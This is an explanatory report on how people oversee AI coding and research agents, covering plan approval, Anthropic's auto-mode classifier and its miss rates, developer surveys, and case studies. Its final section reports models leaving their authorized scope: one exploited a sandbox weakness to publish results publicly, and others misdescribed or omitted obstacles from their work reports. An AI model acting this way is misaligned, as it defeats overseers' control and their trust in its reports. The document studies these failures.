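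Sixty-two per cent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Bypass mode also lets the agent make edits before the user approves a plan.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents. New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to a press report on the study, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

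Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, gives the rates for people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. A turn is one request from the user and the work that follows it. Anthropic says elsewhere that a session typically has about four turns, so these rates amount to roughly one interruption every five sessions for newcomers and every three for experienced users.

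Anthropic attributes the combination to a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action beforehand and instead step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions may follow from turning the prompts off. Someone who no longer sees prompts can't refuse one, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. Anthropic similarly suspects that a change in its users partly explains why the longest turns became shorter, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

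Interrupting is still a weaker safeguard than a gate, because the agent may do something irreversible before anyone looks at the screen.

People seem to keep control of the general approach while leaving the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classify each as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

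These users weren't necessarily approving plans. Someone who writes "copy the data on Tuesday night and keep the old database" has made two planning decisions before the agent has proposed anything. The study supports the idea that people care most about the approach, but it doesn't show whether they need a separate approval step to express their preferences. When users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Letting Claude decide on the approach was thus associated with longer stretches of unsupervised work, though the tasks may also have differed.

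The study can't show whether either division of labour produced better software. Anthropic didn't observe what happened to the code after each session, and it judged success from signs in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user saying the job was done.

### From prompts to auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Until then, Claude Code had by default asked before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the company made the change because users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some had responded by switching off the checks altogether.

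In auto mode, the screening classifier makes most approval decisions instead of the user. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A fast check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reconsiders them. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

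In tests at launch, Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't obviously authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode might be worse for someone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

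By August it was recommending auto mode to nearly everyone, based partly on the experiment in which 1,053 testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

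This evidence is useful because the harm came from ordinary work. But people in the two groups chose their own modes and may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions for trivial reasons more often, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Anthropic said it planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers within about a month. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organizations switched.

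### The claim of 25 per cent more pull requests

Anthropic also says that, among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't say over what period, how many people it counted, or whether a pull request had to be accepted to count as shipped.

The larger problem is that auto mode was optional when Anthropic made the comparison. The developers who turned on a new feature for long unattended tasks may already have been the product's heaviest users. If they opened 25 pull requests a month before auto mode existed while their colleagues opened 20, the comparison would show a 25 per cent advantage even if the mode had no effect. Anthropic doesn't report what the same developers produced before they switched.

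A count of pull requests also omits their size, the faults in them and the time others spend reviewing them. An agent that splits one change into three raises the count without doing more work. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, a surge in pull requests came with much less human review of each one.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate from its own rollout. In August it made auto mode the default for Team customers but left it optional for Enterprise customers. It could compare how each group's output changed over the same weeks, counting everyone whether or not they kept the new setting, so that the enthusiasm of early adopters wouldn't distort the result. It could then check how many of the extra changes developers later reversed.

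Auto mode removes dozens of short interruptions spread through a session, whereas plan approval usually adds one or a few long ones, so even a reliable figure of 25 per cent wouldn't measure the burden of plan approval.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that with auto mode Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure is also weak evidence of better work, because removing most of the prompts would lengthen the gaps between them whether or not the work improved.

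The customers' accounts give a better idea of where the saved time might come from. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. With per-action approval, it might have stopped at the first prompt and waited all night. His team gives its overnight agents tasks with a metric to improve, so the agents can measure their own progress. Other tasks, such as finding out why customers abandon their baskets, have no such metric at the start.

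### What became of plan approval

The new default replaces per-action approval. Plan mode is still available, but users have to choose it. In an ordinary session, the agent can now go from a request to changed files without showing anyone a plan. If the retailer's engineer never used plan mode, she would previously have seen an approval prompt for each step of the migration. Now she might see neither the steps nor a plan unless the classifier blocks something or Claude decides to ask her.

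It is unclear whether people now approve more plans or fewer. The August announcement uses the 39 per cent figure to argue against permission prompts, but does not report how many sessions involve a plan. People who no longer have to answer prompts may have more patience for reading a plan, or they may get used to not being asked anything.

The classifier checks whether the user authorized the actions that follow a plan, but it doesn't judge the plan on the user's behalf. Anthropic put switching into and out of plan mode on its list of actions that go ahead without a check. Because the classifier reads the user's messages but not Claude's prose, how the user approves a plan may matter. If the engineer types "keep the old database", the classifier can apply that instruction later. If she only deletes the plan's line about the database and presses "approve", the classifier may have nothing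 in her own words about it, depending on how the software passes along the edited plan.

Some customers have kept a planning stage but don't have a person approve the plan. In the standard process Vorwerck describes at the healthcare company Garner Health, an agent researches the task, records its findings, challenges its own assumptions and then starts implementing. It stops for a person only when it needs information it can't find.

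Others have restored human review for particular actions. A cloud engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action himself. The Nuro engineer reviews anything that Claude wants to post on a colleague's code, and the platform manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their satisfaction isn't surprising. It is more informative that all three kept control of actions that would be hard to undo.

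### Approving without looking closely

Independent researchers rarely have access to the companies' records, so they have had to ask developers what they do. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed coding agent users in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions through social media, referrals and the paid research site Prolific, and kept 203. Most of the discarded responses were completed implausibly fast, and others were duplicates, incomplete or apparently written by a language model. The typical participant had used agents for a year, and about half used them daily.

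Of the 203 respondents, 130 (64 per cent) said that they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36 per cent, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent. Some of this may be sensible, because looking up documentation doesn't need careful review each time, but it is harder to defend approving access to passwords this way.

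People who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving actions this way was more common among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who knew of none (43 per cent). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and grow careless.

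The survey had no question about how people review plans, but some answers are relevant. 34 per cent of respondents gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, while 53 per cent did so in testing. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than requested (51 per cent). A reviewer could catch the first two in a plan, but the third usually appears only after work has begun.

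Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59 per cent wanted it to check with them when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not. This is the closest the survey comes to showing a demand for re-approval. Overall, more developers wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code (65 per cent) or when the instructions were ambiguous (57 per cent) than when the agent departed from the plan.

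These habits are self-reported. Wu and colleagues used a convenience sample, and nearly two thirds of the participants who gave a country lived in the United States, so the 64 per cent figure isn't an estimate for developers in general. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 97 per cent, because someone can read a command closely and still approve it.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Interviews give more detail about what people do with a plan after they approve it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all the developers used agents at least several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

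Many of these developers put a lot of effort into planning. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, divided the job into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they meant. They did this partly to reduce the reviewing and repairing they had to do later. One difficulty was knowing how much detail to give. "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code," one said. But writing too much detail could take more time than the agent saved.

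When the agent had finished, some used the plan again, treating it as a faithful account of what the agent had done and checking it instead of the code. One developer said that he looked at the plan, mentioned anything he didn't like, and didn't care what the agent did in between. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five of the 17 participants for this habit, and regard such shortcuts as necessary when agents produce more output than people can read.

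The shortcut is reliable only to the extent that the agent follows the plan, and in the strict tests by Oota and colleagues agents often skipped or reordered steps. It also makes plan review, which is meant as a safeguard, a reason not to check what the agent did. An engineer who worked hard on the migration plan may feel that she already knows what happened, and that feeling is likely to be stronger the more carefully she reviewed it.

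The developers rarely watched the agent work, although doing so could have revealed departures from the plan. Their tasks were small and the agents finished quickly, so they usually waited for the result. A few had tried to correct an agent partway through a task and found that this didn't work reliably. One said that giving the agent new information didn't get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite his request and start again. If that is common, replanning means discarding work as well as waiting for re-approval. However, agents have improved since the summer of 2025, and these developers had not tried long tasks.

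### Planning more in order to supervise less

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work rather than relying only on their recollections. Each developer had at least three years' experience and brought a task from a current project, such as moving a blog to PostgreSQL. They worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then each drew a diagram of how they supervise agents.

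The researchers used the diagrams to analyse 102 discussions on Reddit, containing 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026. They started from 41,757 posts in three forums and used a language model to find the threads with the most discussion of supervision.

In both sources, developers revised a plan several times, alone or with the agent, before they let the agent start. Some had a second model from another company criticize the plan until the two models agreed. Others asked the agent to interview them about anything missing. This suggests that many plans go through several rejections without anyone seeing this as failure, which supports reading the 39 per cent as refinement. It doesn't show what share of Claude Code's rejections are of this kind.

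The Reddit users also said they wrote plans to keep an agent within bounds, listing what it must not do, which files it could change and what would count as finished. Some had the software repeat the goal to the agent at every prompt, much like the reminders that helped SWE-agent in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

In return, they expected to supervise less during the work. Some said that a good plan let an agent run for days, or finish in a single pass with no corrections. These accounts may not be typical, because people with a striking success are more likely to post about it and Park and colleagues selected the threads for detail. Other comments described agents that changed the criteria, added work nobody had requested or drifted further from the plan with each round of fixes.

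Even developers who planned carefully relied on checking the result. One of the 19 developers explained that a plan can't include everything he intends, so the agent guesses the rest, and he sees those guesses only in the finished work. When developers noticed a fundamental problem during execution, they stopped the agent and went back to planning.

Park and colleagues didn't test whether any of this improved the software or saved time overall. They suggest that future studies measure whether more effort in planning reduces later correction. Planning saves time only if it takes less time than the repairs it prevents, and the developers who praised their plans couldn't know how long the same job would have taken without them.

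### Plan files in public repositories

Plans that developers save alongside their code could provide such a comparison. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public software projects on 14 May 2026 for plans in the folders that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini tools might use. They found 85 plan files in only ten projects, with 66 of the files in a single project. This low count is weak evidence of how many people use plans, because most plans probably stay on the developer's own machine or in another folder.

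The plan files a reviewer may have to read averaged 876 words and ranged from 116 to 5,227. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes just under four minutes to read and the longest about 22, not counting time spent checking it against the code. The most common contents were the steps to take, the files to change and the tests to run. Most of the plans were for maintenance, new features, testing and similar work. None was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring possible designs, so the collection contains little of the most open-ended work.

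Developers changed only seven of the 85 files after first saving them. The plans may have needed no changes, or the work may have changed without anyone updating the files. A project's history doesn't show which happened, whether an agent followed the plan, or whether a person approved it.

Abubakar and colleagues leave open whether the plans improved anything. They propose comparing changes with and without a plan in the project that has 66 plan files, measuring how quickly the team accepted each change and how often it later reversed one, and controlling for author and change size. One developer contributed 64 of the 66 files, so this would mostly compare that person's planned and unplanned work. If that developer saved plans mainly for difficult changes, the planned changes could take longer to accept and be reversed more often even if every plan had helped.

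## Case reports: Mars rover drives, research projects and agents that left their authorized scope

Usage figures show how many plans people reject, but not how any particular job turned out. A case report can trace one job from its first plan to its result, including when the plan stopped fitting the facts. A single case can show that something is possible, and sometimes why it happened, but not how often it happens or how the same job would have gone under a different arrangement.

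### Planning drives on Mars

Nobody can steer a Mars rover from Earth in real time, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive. Instead, the rover's human drivers study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition, mark out a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and transmit it. The rover drives the route, and the drivers see how it went only later, when they plan the next one. NASA says its drivers have worked this way for 28 years, over several missions.

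In December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover for NASA, had Anthropic's AI model Claude plan two of the rover's drives. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

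The AI drafted the route "without the input of human route planners", as the announcement says, but people took part in approving it. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that models more than 500,000 variables, and also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

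Claude had not seen the ground-level photographs, so the drivers were supplying missing information, as the retailer's engineer did when she moved the closure to Tuesday. If JPL gave the model those photographs at the start, this particular edit might become unnecessary. However, NASA says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Claude not having seen the photographs.

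According to Anthropic, which supplied the model, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. NASA's announcement gives no figure. The estimate covers only planning, so the signal delay and the drive itself take as long as before. A driver who checks a route against the photographs also still does some of the work of planning it.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. Even a planner whose routes failed three times in ten would succeed twice in a row about half the time. Because the rover drove the edited routes, we also don't know whether the originals would have worked. JPL could find out more easily than most organizations by running both versions of many routes through its simulation, though a simulation can't reveal a hazard that is missing from its terrain data.

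In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. In the break-even formula, H would be the loss of the rest of the mission, so careful review is worth hours of an engineer's time even if it has only a small chance of preventing that loss.

Asking for approval at every obstacle, however, would be far too slow. A question and its answer take about 40 minutes to travel between the planets. If Perseverance had stopped for approval after every ten metres of its 246-metre drive, the 24 stops would have added 16 hours, not counting the time people needed to look at the pictures. Stopping every 100 metres would have added 80 minutes, more than half as long as the drive itself took.

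The rover therefore has AutoNav, which steers it around obstacles between waypoints. AutoNav works only from the rover's own viewpoint and can't plan far ahead, so it complements the approved route without replacing it. The drivers review the route before the drive. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that they later study why the rover took one path over another.

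NASA wants to extend this autonomy. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it could help missions operate more efficiently, respond to difficult terrain and do more science as the distance from Earth grows. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, expects it to help with drives of a kilometre or more while reducing the operators' workload. These benefits are expected rather than measured, but the statements show that an organization with a great deal to lose still considers some waiting not worthwhile.

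Driving also has a clear goal, even though the terrain is uncertain. The rover should reach the last waypoint undamaged. It is much harder to specify which rocks are worth visiting, and the mission's scientists still decide that.

### Research with a person at every stage

In research, an early result can change the question as well as how to answer it. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that worked alone on machine-learning projects with agents that a researcher guided. The system takes a research idea from a person, reviews the literature, writes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a report. In the guided version, a researcher checks the work after each stage and either lets the agents continue or has them repeat the stage with notes for improvement. The check after the planning stage therefore serves as plan approval.

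The agents used three OpenAI models to write 15 papers alone on five set questions, and ten doctoral students rated them. Outside reviewers later rated the guided papers, for which the agents ran almost entirely on one of those models, o1-mini. The table compares only papers written with o1-mini. The overall score is out of 10 and the others are out of 4.

| Measure | Agents alone | Guided by a researcher |
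|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Clarity | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Presentation | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Significance | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution | 2.2 | 2.13 |

Guidance made the papers sounder and easier to read but barely affected their importance. Both groups of papers also scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted in 2024 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

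The comparison is weak because the sample was probably small and the topics differed. Schmidgall and colleagues had each researcher guide two papers, but they don't state prominently how many researchers took part. Every average for each type of topic is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests four researchers and eight papers. Half of the guided papers were on subjects the researchers chose. Guided papers on the set questions averaged 4.5, so the gain was slightly larger there, but that average probably covers only four papers.

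The researchers who guided the agents rated the quality of the experiments at 2.38 out of 5 and the tool's usefulness at 3.75, lower than the 3.2 and 4.3 from students who read unguided o1-mini papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. A student reading a finished paper doesn't know what else someone had asked for, so the two groups may have applied different standards.

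We can't tell how much of the gain came from approving the plan, since people intervened at every stage. The study also doesn't report how much time the researchers spent giving guidance. An unguided run with o1-mini took about an hour, including 52 seconds to write the plan. If a researcher spent 15 minutes at each of the seven checkpoints, including a last one after the agents revise the report, the checks would take an hour and 45 minutes, which is longer than the unguided run.

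A model reviewer would save most of that time, but the automated reviewers in this study scored papers far too high. They gave the unguided papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for accepted NeurIPS papers, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

### Six days without an approval gate

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave much newer agents a harder test. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had authors from the original papers grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data reaching a tabular model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for running experiments.

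The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow.

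Nobody approved the agents' plans, so the study doesn't test plan approval, but it does show when human review would have been needed. The original authors considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and noted that they resembled their own early ideas, so a reviewer at the start would probably have approved the plans. The agents went wrong later, when they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as decisive and settled for less ambitious claims.

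The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. He would probably have refused if the agent had needed his approval to stop trying to build a detector and argue that none could work.

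Asking him would have taken little of the available time. If the agent had sought re-approval each of the six times it dropped an approach, and each answer had taken 2.2 hours (the median time to merge reviewed code changes in the earlier study of pull requests), it would have waited about 13 hours. It still had about 110 hours left before its original deadline. On a job this long, waiting for a few important decisions may take much less time than pursuing the wrong approach.

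A refusal might not have produced a better idea, though. AI reviewers criticized the agents' work over many rounds and raised most of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. A human reviewer might have had to supply the new direction, in which case the benefit would have come from that person's expertise as well as from the approval gate.

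The design had one gate, which a helper agent rather than a person could waive. Kirgis and colleagues told the two agents not to start writing until they had explored for 48 hours, unless the helper judged the exploration sufficient sooner. Both still committed themselves too early. As the days went on, they also ignored other instructions, including the paper's length limit, so they might also have ignored an instruction to ask before changing the plan.

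The researchers found similar problems when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and coding software. But two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, and they published reviews and other records so that readers could check their interpretation.

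A useful next experiment would give the same question to several agents and require some of them to get a researcher's approval before abandoning a hypothesis. The researcher could answer only yes or no for half of those agents and suggest alternatives for the rest. Comparing the results would begin to show how much of any benefit comes from requiring approval and how much from the researcher's suggestions.

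### How often researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a broader figure, drawn from the work of the company's own researchers. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers six months, relies on an AI classifier's judgment of whether each task succeeded, and excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

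An intervention isn't necessarily a re-approval, since a researcher might have corrected a mistake, answered a question or changed her mind about what she wanted. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show whether they would have failed without the intervention. But it does suggest that a single approval at the start often doesn't end a person's involvement, even on tasks that are shorter and usually better defined than a research project.

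This matters more when one person supervises several agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI doesn't report how long agents waited for people, which would be a more direct measure of how much oversight slows the work.

People apparently still do most of the high-level planning. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce. That share would be small even if the agents did most of the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code and logs that follow from it.

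### Agents that left their authorized scope

In July 2026 OpenAI reported more serious problems with an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around it.

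In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which called for publishing results on a public site. The software was supposed to block outside access, but the model found a weakness in it.

The plan to improve the benchmark result was legitimate, and the model succeeded, so this differs from an agent misunderstanding its task. Reviewing the plan couldn't have prevented the publication, because that step arose during the work.

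OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. Checking actions one at a time wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable-looking actions could lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

In effect, the monitor can trigger re-approval without a request from the executor. This matters because an agent that is already ignoring its limits is unlikely to request permission to cross them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. These results are encouraging,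 but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, partly on the kinds of failure that had led it to build them.

Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't met the company's standard on either point.

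The same model had become better at finishing tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Both matter on open-ended work.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Unlike an instruction, this limit is enforced, but it also rules out work that needs the internet.

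Reporting remains a problem in the new release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model released with it more often left obstacles out of their reports on their work. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. Before using Astra more widely inside the company, it built a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

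Re-approval fails when an agent leaves obstacles out of its report. If the retailer's executor replaced the all-zero dates with guesses and reported only that the copy had succeeded, the engineer would never learn that she had a decision to make. She needs a list of rejected and altered rows from the database software itself, and she needs software to enforce the limits she approved.

None of these reports gives the share of ordinary jobs in which an agent left its scope, so the engineer can't use them to estimate how likely her executor is to do so. They show that this can happen with capable models at a company that was looking for it. For an action she can't undo, that is enough reason not to rely on the plan's wording.

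Stricter limits also have drawbacks. In August 2026, OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline, so most of the hardware stayed in use. The figures don't show whether the substitute work was as valuable, or how long the restrictions delayed the work on Astra.
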